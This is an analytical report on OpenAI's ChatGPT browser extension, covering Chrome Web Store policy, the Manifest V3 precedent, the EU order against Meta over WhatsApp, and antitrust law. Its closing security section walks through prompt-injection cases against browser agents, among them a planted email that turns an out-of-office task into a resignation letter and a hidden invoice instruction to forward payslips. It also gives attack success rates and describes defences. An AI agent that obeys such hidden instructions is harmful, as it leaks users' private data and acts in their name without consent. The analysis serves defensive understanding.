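Most people get their extensions from the Chrome Web Store, where Google reviews them. The store's *Program Policies* require an extension to have a single purpose that is "narrow and easy to understand". The ChatGPT extension answers questions, fills in forms, sorts tabs and searches the browsing history. OpenAI can reasonably describe these as one purpose, assisting the user, and Google has evidently accepted it. But one of Google's examples of a violation is a toolbar that offers a broad array of functions, so a stricter reviewer could object.

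Google also requires extensions to request the narrowest permissions their features need, and it forbids developers to "future proof" an extension by asking for access that only a later feature would use. This limits the advantage of getting broad access at the start. OpenAI's October upgrade seems to comply, since the Codex extension already controlled web pages in May and needed most of the same permissions.

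Another rule bars extensions from sending messages on the user's behalf unless the user can confirm the content and the recipients. An agent that drafts a reply and waits for approval follows this rule, but one that answers thirty routine emails overnight would probably break it. Gemini isn't an extension and doesn't go through the store. Google says Gemini should also ask before sending a message, but Google could relax that requirement without changing the rule for extensions.

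Google also bans extensions that help people gain unauthorised access to website content, for instance by bypassing a paywall or login. A shop that objects to AI agents could argue that an agent extension breaks this rule. It is unclear whether Google would agree, since the agent uses the customer's own account, and the Ninth Circuit's ruling for Perplexity would help the AI company's case.

The rules on remote code matter even more to how an agent works. Under Google's *Additional Requirements for Manifest V3*, reviewers must be able to tell everything an extension does from the code its developer submits. An extension may fetch data from elsewhere but not program logic, and it may not contain an interpreter that runs "complex commands fetched from a remote source", even if those commands arrive as data.

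The ChatGPT extension comes close to that description, because it carries out commands from an AI model on OpenAI's servers. Nobody reading the extension's code could predict which buttons it will press. However, one of Google's two exceptions is for commands sent through Chrome's debugger. The extension has permission to use the debugger, so this exception probably covers much of what it does. Google could narrow the exception by editing a paragraph of its policy.

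Google also controls the debugger. Its *chrome.debugger* interface lets extensions use 27 groups of commands, including those for input, page content and network traffic. Google withholds the others "for security reasons", including the group that controls the browser as a whole, which can, for example, grant a website access to the camera. The debugger disconnects when the user closes the tab or opens Chrome's developer tools there, which would interrupt an agent in the middle of a task.

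The side panel is less restricted and can use every function available to the extension. But it can open only when the user does something, such as clicking a button, so ChatGPT can't appear on its own when someone reaches a long form. Chrome lists its own panels first in the panel menu. Google also requires that a panel not "hijack" browsing or search, a vague standard for an assistant that some people use in place of Google Search.

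Google may change these policies at any time and tells developers about changes by email. If it can't work out what an extension does, it may reject the extension or remove it from the store. Removal normally applies worldwide and is permanent unless the developer fixes the problem. The developer can appeal once.

Review can also slow a company down. Bay (2026), in *Chrome Web Store updates*, acknowledged that a surge in submissions had lengthened reviews, though Google says it has since brought review times back to normal. Since 20 August, Google has also limited the number of extensions per publisher, to two by default. OpenAI publishes at least two, ChatGPT and ChatGPT search, but the limit is unlikely to hold it back because it can keep the extensions it had already published and ask for a higher limit.

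Most of these rules are reasonable. Any responsible store would want to know what an extension does and would discourage it from requesting more access than it needs. The rules are a risk for OpenAI because they leave so much to the judgement of Google, whose reviewers decide what counts as a single purpose or a hijacked search.

### Has Google acted against AI agents?

Google's main 2026 policy change that mentions AI protects companies like OpenAI. *Chrome Web Store policy updates* (Walton, 2026) announced a ban on extensions designed to get around the safeguards or usage limits of AI services. The ban would cover, for example, an extension that tricked ChatGPT into answering forbidden questions. Google began enforcing it on 1 August.

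Two other changes in the same announcement affect agents indirectly. An extension may now collect only data that is strictly necessary for its stated purpose, and it must prominently disclose all data collection, including later changes. An agent often reads a whole page to find one line. Google could treat that as necessary, because the agent can't know where the line is before reading the page. A narrower interpretation would cause trouble for both the ChatGPT and Claude extensions.

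No public dispute seems to have arisen in 2026 in which Google removed or restricted an AI company's agent extension. The year's best-known disputes over agents involved a website, Amazon, rather than a browser maker. OpenAI expanded its extension considerably in the months after Google brought auto browse to Chrome.

Google also benefits from AI extensions. *What's new in web extensions* (Mihajlija, 2026) reports that 17% of the extensions created for the store over the previous year use AI, and that monthly registrations of new developers more than doubled. People who can get ChatGPT in Chrome have one less reason to leave for Comet. A general rule against AI extensions would hurt thousands of developers and make Chrome less attractive, so if Google wanted to disadvantage OpenAI, it would more likely use a narrower measure.

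Google's products for employers could give Gemini an advantage over ChatGPT. *Google adds security controls for AI agents in Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) describes tools that can stop employees' data from reaching public language models and can flag extensions that may be copying page content. In the same announcement, Google promoted the safeguards around its own auto browse. An IT department could easily conclude that Gemini is safer than ChatGPT.

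However, the department makes that decision, and it has good reasons to want such tools no matter who sells them. An employer might well block the ChatGPT extension even if Google had no assistant of its own.

### Manifest V3 and the ad blockers

Google has changed the rules for extensions before, despite strong objections from extension developers. It proposed Manifest V3, the current format and rules for Chrome extensions, in 2018, and finished turning off the previous version, Manifest V2, for ordinary users in 2025.

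The dispute was mainly about ad blockers. When someone opens a news site, the browser sends separate requests for the text, the pictures and the advertisements. Before Manifest V3, an ad blocker could examine each request as it happened and decide whether to stop it. Under Manifest V3, the ad blocker gives Chrome a list of rules in advance, and Chrome applies them. The ad blocker can still block a known advertising server, but it can no longer judge each request as it happens.

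Google argued that the change would improve privacy and speed because extensions would no longer need to see everything the browser loaded. Critics, including the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, replied that it would weaken tools people use to protect themselves, and pointed out that Google earns most of its money from advertising. Google postponed the change several times and raised the limits on the number of rules, but went ahead with it.

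uBlock Origin, a free ad blocker with tens of millions of users, stopped working in Chrome as a result. Its developer, Raymond Hill, had prepared a version called uBlock Origin Lite that follows the new rules but has fewer features. Other companies adapted their ad blockers and kept their names.

The practical damage was smaller than many had feared. Karlo Lukic and Lazaros Papadopoulos (2025), in *Privacy vs. Profit*, compared old and new versions of several ad blockers on the same websites and found no statistically significant drop in how well the new ones blocked ads or trackers. The study doesn't settle whether the new versions will keep up when websites find new ways to evade them, which is when the lost flexibility would matter most.

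The debugger is OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the function that ad blockers lost. If Google stopped letting extensions use it, ChatGPT could still run small programs inside a page to read the text and simulate clicks. But websites can distinguish simulated clicks from those that come through the browser, and some ignore the simulated ones, so the agent would probably fail more often. Gemini would work as before because it is part of Chrome.

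Google could defend such a decision on security grounds, and might be right. The debugger is one of the most powerful tools an extension can have, and a malicious extension could do serious harm with it. The ad blockers' case is a worrying precedent for OpenAI because Google had both a plausible security argument and a commercial interest in the change, and outsiders couldn't tell how much each had counted. However, the whole process took about seven years. OpenAI built its extension in a fraction of that time, so it would have plenty of time to respond to a change announced that far ahead.

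### Meta and the chatbots on WhatsApp

Meta acted much faster. In October 2025 it introduced a policy that excluded other companies' general-purpose AI assistants from its business tools for WhatsApp, according to *Must Meta open WhatsApp to competing AI assistants*, by the law firm Steptoe. People could write to ChatGPT, Perplexity or smaller assistants such as Luzia in WhatsApp until January 2026, when the policy took effect for existing services, according to *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* (2026). After that, Meta's own assistant was the only one available in WhatsApp.

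The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in December 2025. By February it had reached the preliminary view that it might need to intervene before the investigation ended. Meta then offered to let its competitors back in for a fee, which Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called "not economically sustainable for competitors".

On 9 June the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp (European Commission, 2026, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta could be fined up to 10% of its annual revenue if it doesn't comply (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal, and complained that the Commission was giving "OpenAI and some of the largest companies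 in the world" free use of a product that many European businesses pay for.

Meta's complaint has some force, because OpenAI is already well established. But the Commission also worried that smaller companies would suffer harm that was hard to undo. People are still choosing an assistant, so a newcomer without access to WhatsApp for a few months could permanently lose users. The full decision came out in October. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that competitors didn't need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified the exclusion, and that the fee had restored meaningful access.

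The case shows that a platform owner with its own assistant may shut out competitors within months. The remedy is fairly encouraging, at least in Europe, where regulators got OpenAI's access back about five months after it ended. But a company couldn't count on getting such an order. This was only the second of its kind under the EU's current competition procedure, after one against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019, according to PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants*.

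If Google removed the ChatGPT extension, regulators would also have a weaker case against Google than they had against Meta. People could still use ChatGPT's website in Chrome. They would lose only ChatGPT's ability to read and control their other tabs, so it would be harder to argue that Google had driven ChatGPT out of the market.

### When platform owners compete with their partners

Economists have studied what happens when a platform owner starts selling something that its partners already sell. Their results are mixed.

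In *Competing with Complementors* (2018), Feng Zhu and Qihong Liu studied Amazon, which sells its own goods alongside those of outside sellers on its website. They tracked more than 160,000 products that only outside sellers offered and found that Amazon had begun selling about 3% of them ten months later. Amazon tended to choose popular, well-rated products, which suggests that it was targeting its partners' successful products. Customers benefited because shipping became cheaper for these products, and demand rose. Small sellers who had faced Amazon's competition then seemed less inclined to expand their business on the site.

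In *Threat of Platform-Owner Entry and Complementor Responses*, Wen Wen and Feng Zhu (2019) compared apps on Android, Google's phone operating system, that seemed likely to face competition from Google with apps that didn't. Developers facing the threat put less work into improving the affected apps and raised those apps' prices. They shifted their innovation to new apps and to others that Google wasn't threatening. Wen and Zhu note that this may have reduced waste, since many apps offered similar features.

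A third study, *Does Platform Owner's Entry Crowd Out Innovation?* (Jens Foerderer and colleagues, 2018), found the opposite effect on innovation. It used the release of Google Photos in 2015 as a natural experiment, following 6,620 Android apps and comparing photography apps with similar apps in categories that Google hadn't entered. After Google Photos came out, the photography apps became 9.6% more likely to receive a major update. The researchers' explanation was that Google's app got more people interested in photography apps generally, and developers responded to the demand. Larger developers with a wider range of products benefited most.

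OpenAI resembles those larger developers much more than a small Amazon seller. It has hundreds of millions of users of its own and several other ways to reach them. Google's promotion of Gemini may also help the extension by teaching people that an assistant can fill in a form for them, because some of those people will prefer the assistant they already know.

The comparison may be limited. In these studies, the partners entered the market first and the platform owner followed. Google added Gemini to Chrome in May 2025, a year before OpenAI's extension, so OpenAI knew about the competition when it decided to invest.

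There may also be less room in the market for several assistants than for several photo apps. People can easily edit pictures in one app and store them in another, but an assistant becomes more useful as it learns about its user, which gives people a reason to settle on one.

The studies also measure the effects of competition, but OpenAI worries more about exclusion. Google Photos didn't stop other apps from opening the phone's pictures. We can't use averages from these markets to predict what would happen to ChatGPT in Chrome if Google took away its access to the debugger.

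### Other browsers and OpenAI's own

One reply to these worries is that the extension no longer depends on Chrome alone. Since August it has worked in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi. Belfiore (2026), in *ChatGPT peut désormais interagir avec vos onglets de Chrome*, presented the October upgrade as being for Edge, Opera and Brave users too. If Google made the extension useless in Chrome, OpenAI could tell users to switch to one of these browsers and keep the extension.

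But this would mean asking people to change browsers, which OpenAI found difficult with Atlas. Some of the alternatives also belong to competitors. Microsoft has its own assistant, Copilot, in Edge, and Opera makes an AI browser called Neon. OpenAI would still depend on a browser maker with its own assistant, although a smaller company might be more eager to have ChatGPT in its browser.

Like Atlas, all four browsers are also built on Chromium, which Google leads. Because the code is open source, Google can't take back what it has already released. Other browser makers can keep a function that Google removes, but they then have to maintain it themselves as the rest of the code changes. When Google dropped its old extension rules in favor of Manifest V3, Brave promised to keep supporting some of the affected extensions, including uBlock Origin. This took extra work, so Brave limited it to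 a few extensions that its users particularly valued.

Atlas would still have left OpenAI dependent on Google, though in different ways. With its own Chromium browser, OpenAI could decide which functions its agent got, and Google's reviewers could not remove the product. But OpenAI still relied on Google for most of the browser's code and on the Chrome Web Store for add-ons. The extension gives Google more direct control, because Google can remove it from the store. All four other browsers can also install extensions from the Chrome Web Store, so a removal would affect any of their users who got ChatGPT there.

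A version for Firefox or Safari would provide more independence, since neither uses Chromium. OpenAI's August release covered neither of them.

The built-in browser is a better fallback. Users of the ChatGPT desktop app already have it, so OpenAI wouldn't have to persuade them to install anything. OpenAI can also support functions such as site tools in it without waiting for Google. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity are moving towards assistants that manage a person's digital life from a single window, without a browser. OpenAI has several products that fit this description besides the cloud browser. In late September it introduced "dots", agents that work continuously on their own cloud computer, at first for some of its most expensive plans. ChatGPT can also start a task without a browser when something changes in a connected app.

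These alternatives make a ban less harmful to OpenAI, and so less worthwhile for Google. If Google removed the extension, many users would presumably move to the desktop app and do more of their work outside Chrome, which Google wouldn't want.

However, they would lose the convenience of their existing sessions, and Google has some influence even over that. Anthropic's built-in browser can copy logins from Chrome on a Mac but not on Windows, probably because Chrome on Windows encrypts its cookies in a way that keeps other programs from reading them. This encryption protects people against malware that steals cookies, but it also makes switching to another company's browser harder, whether or not Google intended this.

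### What US law requires of Google

In 2025 an OpenAI executive testified that the company would consider buying Chrome. Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, had ruled that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, and the Justice Department had asked him to order the sale of the browser. If OpenAI had bought Chrome, Google and Anthropic would have needed its permission to put their assistants in the browser, as OpenAI now needs Google's.

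In September 2025, Mehta refused to order the sale of Chrome. According to Swartz, Mehta reasoned that AI was already changing competition in search and browsers. OpenAI announced Atlas the following month. Mehta did bar Google from making exclusive deals to distribute Search, Chrome or the Gemini app, and he required it to share some of its search data with competitors. These restrictions don't require Google to give other assistants the same access to Chrome that Gemini has.

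Both sides have appealed. The government wants to keep the finding that Google monopolised search but overturn the part of Mehta's decision that lets Google share advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). A group of states wants the court to ban Google from paying to be the default search engine on phones, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the whole finding thrown out. "Competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," it argues in a brief quoted in MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026).

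The Justice Department and Google jointly asked the court to hear the case as soon as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*). The reported demands on the government's side concern payments, so the appeal seems unlikely to lead to a sale of Chrome. If Google wins, it could escape the existing restrictions.

A second case suggests that American judges are reluctant to break Google up. In September 2026 Judge Leonie Brinkema, who had found that Google illegally monopolised some of the technology behind online advertising, declined to make it sell those businesses. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, Vaheesan (2026) criticised both judges for leaving Google with its "dangerous competitive weapons". Vaheesan works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs supporting the government in both cases, but the article describes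 the outcomes accurately.

US courts rarely force a company to help its competitors. If Google made Chrome less useful to other companies' agents, OpenAI would probably have to show that Google was illegally protecting a monopoly. The ruling on search might help OpenAI, because assistants increasingly answer questions that people used to type into Google. A lawsuit would take years, but Google's lawyers may still advise it to be careful about excluding a well-known competitor while an appeals court is considering how Google treats competitors.

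### What EU law requires

The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes special duties on "gatekeepers", large technology companies that many businesses rely on to reach their customers. The European Commission named Google a gatekeeper in 2023 and listed Chrome among the services the duties cover.

The best-known duty is to show a choice screen. Under Article 6(3), a gatekeeper must let people easily change certain default settings and, in some cases, show them a list of alternatives the first time they use a product. Someone setting up a new Android phone in the EU can therefore choose a browser from a list instead of getting Chrome by default.

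This rule doesn't cover a browser inside an AI app. TNW wrote in August that Anthropic has no duty to offer a choice of browser in Claude, because Anthropic isn't a gatekeeper and Claude isn't one of the services the Commission has listed. TNW also noted that users never open Claude's built-in browser as a separate product, since Claude opens it when a task needs a website. The same reasoning seems to apply to ChatGPT's built-in browser, unless the Commission decides to treat OpenAI as a gatekeeper as well.

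TNW considers this a gap, because people end up with a browser they "were never asked about". That description is fair, but the choice screen is meant to stop the owner of a dominant product from steering people to its other products. People who install the ChatGPT app choose it themselves rather than having their phone's maker choose it for them, and their ordinary browser stays the same. The objection would be stronger if most people reached the web through an assistant.

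The choice screen does little to help OpenAI's extension either. It offers a choice between browsers, and a person who picks Chrome can use only the extensions Google allows. OpenAI has had no standalone browser to list since it closed Atlas. The closure made little difference here, because Atlas never ran on phones, where people in the EU usually see the screen.

Another part of the Act, Article 6(7), requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free access to the same operating system or virtual assistant features that its own products use. This is a more natural basis than the choice screen for the EU's effort to open Android to other assistants, which TNW mentions. But the article names only operating systems and virtual assistants, so OpenAI would have difficulty using it for its browser extension. A similar rule for Chrome would let OpenAI ask for some of what Gemini has, such as signing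 in with saved passwords.

That leaves the EU's ordinary competition law, which the Commission used against Meta. It forbids dominant companies from abusing their position, whatever the product. If Google shut ChatGPT out of Chrome to favour Gemini, the Commission could investigate and perhaps issue another temporary order. It has little reason to do so for now, because the ChatGPT extension works in Chrome in Europe and Gemini in Chrome hadn't reached any EU country as of August.

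## Security when an agent uses a person's accounts

Prompt injection does the most damage in a signed-in session. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) lists forwarding a private email, sending money and deleting files among the things a misled agent could do. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that an agent is exposed if it can "both read private data and take action on the user's behalf". Mailboxes are especially risky because strangers can put text in them, they are full of private information, and an agent can send messages from them. An attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises one of them.

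In one of OpenAI's tests of Atlas, a user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a malicious email in the inbox and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. The attack took place entirely in the mailbox, which the agent needed for the task, so blocking its access to the user's other accounts would not have prevented it.

### What a misled agent can reach

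Attackers often want something the agent's task doesn't involve. For example, a user might ask an agent to collect the month's invoices from a vendor portal, and one invoice might contain a hidden instruction to find the user's payslips in their email and send them to a stranger.

With an extension, the person is probably already signed in to the mailbox, so the payslips are lost unless a site approval or another safeguard stops the agent. With a built-in browser that has only the portal's login, the agent couldn't open the mailbox, but it could still do damage in the portal, such as by changing a delivery address.

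The built-in browser's protection tends to weaken with use because, as Anthropic warns, logins there carry over to later sessions. Someone might sign in to their email for one task, forget about it, and ask the agent for the invoices a month later. The agent may then be able to open the mailbox, even though the new task has nothing to do with it. ChatGPT's cloud browser has the same weakness.

| Setup | Accounts within reach at first | How more accounts come within reach | What else the agent may reach |
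| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extension | All those signed in to in that Chrome profile | The user signs in to more sites in everyday browsing | Open tabs and, in ChatGPT's case, browsing history if the user agrees |
| Built-in browser | None | The user imports logins or signs in there | Websites on the user's office network |
| Cloud browser | None | The user signs in there | Little or nothing on the user's computer or office network |

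Connected apps can undo some of this separation. If ChatGPT is connected directly to the user's email, it can read the messages without a signed-in browser. *Gemini Agent Security Risks*, by the security company Adversa AI, describes this problem in a Google agent that uses a remote browser. The agent reads untrusted web pages, has access to sensitive data in connected apps, and can send information out through its browser. Adversa AI adds that researchers had diverted this agent with the title of a calendar invitation. The company sells security services and has an interest in stressing such risks, but the combination it describes is real.

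Anthropic's warning against using its browsers for financial accounts also covers medical information and other people's personal data. This is hard to reconcile with one of Anthropic's examples for the extension, updating customer records, which are largely other people's personal data.

### Reported flaws in Atlas

ITPro reported that security researchers found several serious flaws in Atlas within days of its release, including one that allowed prompt injection. Analysts at the research firm Gartner advised companies to ban AI browsers.

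In December 2025, OpenAI updated Atlas after its own tests found a new class of prompt injection attacks. It had trained an AI model to look for attacks by rewarding it for the ones that worked. The model could see the target agent's reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. The resignation letter attack came from this work. OpenAI retrained the agent to resist the attacks, strengthened the surrounding safeguards and gave the retrained agent to all Atlas users. It didn't say whether it had also fixed the flaws that outsiders reported in October.

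Closing Atlas removed any faults in the browser's own code, but a model's tendency to follow hidden instructions remains when the same model works through an extension.

Companies also cannot fix that tendency permanently. OpenAI compared prompt injection to online scams and called it "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic wrote in November 2025 that no browser agent is immune to it, and *Get started with Claude in Chrome*, the setup page for Anthropic's extension, still calls the product "risky".

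### How often attacks succeed

AI companies measure an agent's vulnerability to hidden instructions with an attack success rate, usually the share of attempts in which the agent follows them. Anthropic has published detailed rates for browser agents, and its 2025 figures come from tests of its own Chrome extension.

Anthropic's extension began as a limited pilot. When Anthropic opened it to everyone on the Max plan in November 2025, the company compared the pilot's safeguards with improved ones. An automated attacker made 100 attempts in each test environment, trying and combining techniques known to work. Against Claude Sonnet 4, 13.8% of attacks succeeded with no safeguards, 10.7% with the pilot's safeguards and 2.0% with the improved ones. The rates for Claude Opus 4.5, then a new model, were 8.0%, 7.6% and 1.4%.

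The pilot's safeguards had therefore done little, and roughly one attack in ten still succeeded. Improving the safeguards helped much more than changing the model did. Anthropic wrote that even a 1% success rate "still represents meaningful risk".

In July 2026, Anthropic published results from a different test in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety published with its release. Professional testers attacked the models in 129 browser environments that the models had not seen in training. The attacker had ten attempts in each environment, and a program checked whether the attack had worked.

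The models ran in Claude Cowork before it had its built-in browser, so the results probably apply fairly well to the extension.

Anthropic ran the test with no safeguards and then with auto mode, which is labeled "Automatically approve" in the extension's menu. Auto mode checks incoming content for hidden instructions and separately checks the actions Claude is about to take, so an attack has to get past both checks.

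The same system card gives results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that runs public competitions in attacking AI models. Gray Swan developed it with the British and American government institutes for AI testing and several AI companies. The benchmark covers coding, using software tools and operating a computer through its screen, but not browser tasks specifically. The table shows both sets of results for four Claude models, all using extended reasoning.

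| Model | Browser test, no safeguards | Environments where an attack worked, no safeguards | Browser test, auto mode | Gray Swan benchmark, within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% | 5.9% |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0% | 2.0% |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% | 2.6% |
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% | 5.5% |

Nearly a third of attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded without safeguards, but only one succeeded with auto mode on. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can work in a browser fairly safely even if its model is easy to mislead.

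Attacks could still work despite the zeros. If one in a hundred comparable environments had a weakness, a test of 129 environments would still miss it more than a quarter of the time. Anthropic warns that a fixed set of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist those and fall for a new one. But it also points out that its attackers could make many attempts and adapt their methods to the test, which real attackers usually can't do.

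An average success rate can also hide a serious weakness. Without safeguards, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded about 48 times in 1,290 attempts, but all of the successes came from 11 environments, where attacks worked more than four times in ten. An attacker who finds such a weakness can exploit it repeatedly, for example by sending an email to a thousand inboxes.

A user's safety also depends on their settings. The extension's side panel starts in auto mode, but users can switch to "Skip all approvals", which turns off the check on Claude's actions. Cowork still checks incoming content. Anthropic's figures for models without safeguards exclude this content check, so the risk for these users probably lies between the two sets of browser results.

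Users can also choose any public Claude model in the extension, and the newer ones seem to be more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card, but also that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Pogorelec (2026) reported in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model for quick, repetitive work, improved as well. That matters for browser agents because people might use a cheap model for tasks like filling in forms.

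### Comparing OpenAI, Google and Anthropic

OpenAI and Google have published less. In June 2026, VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 gave a single figure for prompt injection, a robustness score of 0.963, down from 0.998 for an earlier model. Google's card for Gemini 3 discussed the model's defences but gave no rate.

According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 shows that the model rarely failed when prompt-injection attacks came directly through the chat, but failed more often when they came through tools and outside content. Browser agents mostly face the second kind. OpenAI does not appear to have published a failure rate for its Chrome extension, and Google does not appear to have published one for Gemini in Chrome.

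OpenAI's score of 0.963 amounts to a failure rate of 3.7%, which matches Opus 5's rate in the browser test only by coincidence. The rates aren't comparable because, as VentureBeat explains, OpenAI used known attacks in one kind of setting, while Anthropic's attackers could adapt.

The same four models rank differently on the two tests in Anthropic's system card. Sonnet 5 was the most resistant to attacks in the browser test and the least resistant on Gray Swan's benchmark. Mythos 5 did well on the benchmark, but nearly 30% of attacks on it succeeded in the browser test. A good score for coding or other tools is therefore weak evidence of how a model will behave in someone's Chrome browser.

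The success rate of attacks also depends on the number of attempts and the agent's environment, so a single figure can make the same model look immune or easy to break. According to VentureBeat's summary of results for Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, a single attack on an agent using a graphical interface worked 17.8% of the time without safeguards. After 200 attempts, the chance that at least one had worked was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked.

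Attack success rates can also change because the test changed. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 in the 2026 browser test. The two tests used different attacks and environments, so the increase doesn't show that Claude became easier to mislead.

Gray Swan's benchmark comes closest to a fair comparison between companies because it uses the same attacks on each model. A single attempt succeeded 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of GPT-5.6. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 20.0% of the time against Sol and 2.0% of the time against Opus 5.

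Even so, the benchmark doesn't compare the two companies' extensions. Gray Swan tested Claude without its special safeguards against prompt injection, but tested other companies' models through their public services, which may have had their own. Models also tend to do worse against attacks that the competition's participants designed for them. For that reason, Anthropic cautioned against comparing Gemini 3.1 Pro directly with the others, and later stopped reporting results for models that had been targets in the competitions.

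### Approvals, blocked sites and automatic checks

The AI company that makes an extension provides most of its defences. It trains the model to ignore hidden instructions and limits what the agent can do if it follows them anyway.

Site approvals limit where the agent can go. The ChatGPT extension prompts the user for approval on each new site. Anthropic has a "Manually approve" mode in which Claude presents a plan naming the websites it will use and needs further permission to go anywhere else. In the invoice example, the user would see a request to open their webmail during a task unrelated to email, which might well make them suspicious.

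But approving a site does not protect against an attack within that site, such as the one that led to the resignation letter. The user also needs a confirmation before the agent sends the message. OpenAI's agents should ask before they send an email or complete a purchase, and OpenAI tells users to check what information they are about to share. A user who reads the confirmation would notice a resignation letter in place of an out-of-office reply.

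According to Anthropic's guide to permissions, Claude asks before it downloads a file, grants an authorisation or enters sensitive information, even on a site the user has permanently allowed. It isn't allowed to make purchases, create accounts or permanently delete files, which is stricter than OpenAI's approach of asking first. This is less convenient, but it means the user can't approve a fraudulent purchase by mistake.

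Anthropic's list of prohibited actions also includes "completing instructions from emails or web content". This is a rather circular protection against prompt injection, because an attack succeeds when the model breaks that rule. Unless separate software enforces the rule, it is only as reliable as the model's training.

Blocking sites is simpler and more reliable. Both of Anthropic's browsers block websites the company considers high-risk. If software enforces the block, it works even when the model has been completely misled. But blocking every site where an agent might do harm would make the agent useless.

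With automatic checks, the user doesn't have to approve every step. In auto mode, if the check blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer way to finish the task or asks the user what to do. If the blocks continue, it goes back to asking for permission at each step. The extra checking uses more of the user's allowance, so people on smaller plans have a reason to turn it off.

In a test version for Macs, Claude can ask 1Password to sign in to a site. The user approves the request with a fingerprint or similar check. Claude never sees the password but can still use the account once signed in, and the same is true of ChatGPT when a user signs in through the form for its cloud browser.

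Users can also reduce the risk by making narrower requests. OpenAI advises against broad ones such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed", because they give hidden instructions more room to influence the agent. A narrow request also makes it easier for an automatic check to detect an action that isn't part of the task.

### Does Google have a security advantage?

Google makes both Gemini and Chrome, so it can build protections for the agent into the browser. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, December 2025) described how the company planned to do this.

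Browsers normally keep websites apart, so that a shop's page can't read the user's email in another tab. An agent weakens this separation because it can read one site and type what it found into another. To limit this, Google keeps two lists for each task, one of the sites Gemini may read and one of the sites where it may also click and type. A separate component, which doesn't see the content of web pages, decides which sites are relevant. Chrome can then withhold everything else from the model, including adverts embedded in a page the model may read.

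In the invoice example, the vendor portal would be on the lists but the mailbox would not. Even if the hidden instruction completely misled the model, the agent couldn't open the mailbox unless the separate component approved it. Google first introduced a simpler version, with a single list of sites where Gemini could both read and act.

Google also restricts the web addresses that the model writes itself. Chrome accepts only known, public ones, because an address can carry private information to whoever runs the website. The rule is fixed, so it doesn't depend on another AI model recognising an attack.

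The other parts of Google's design don't require a company to have its own browser. A second AI model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks whether each action serves the user's request. It receives a description of the action but not the web page, so text on the page can't mislead it directly. Google also scans pages for hidden instructions and requires the user's approval before Gemini visits a banking or medical site. Anthropic's extension already has similar checks and confirmations.

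An AI company could build limits like Google's site lists into its extension, but the company's own software would have to enforce them, as it does with site approvals. Google can enforce the limits in the browser, outside the agent's control.

Google has an advantage because it can build this kind of limit into Chrome, where most people already have their accounts open. OpenAI and Anthropic can't add it to Chrome, but they can build the same kind of limit into their own built-in browsers, and OpenAI could have done so in Atlas.

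The practical value of this advantage is harder to judge. Google uses attack success rates to guide its work on Gemini in Chrome, but Parker gives no figures. Anthropic's results with auto mode came from a product that worked through an extension, which suggests that much of the protection doesn't depend on owning the browser. Parker acknowledges that Google's scanner "cannot flag everything", and Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches.

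Building an assistant into the browser also creates its own risks. Adversa AI's *Google Workspace Gemini Agent Security Risks* cites a flaw, CVE-2026-0628, that let a malicious extension take over Gemini's panel in Chrome. Google fixed it in a January 2026 Chrome update. An attacker who controls that panel may gain access that Chrome doesn't give to ordinary extensions, so a flaw there can be more serious than the same flaw in an extension.
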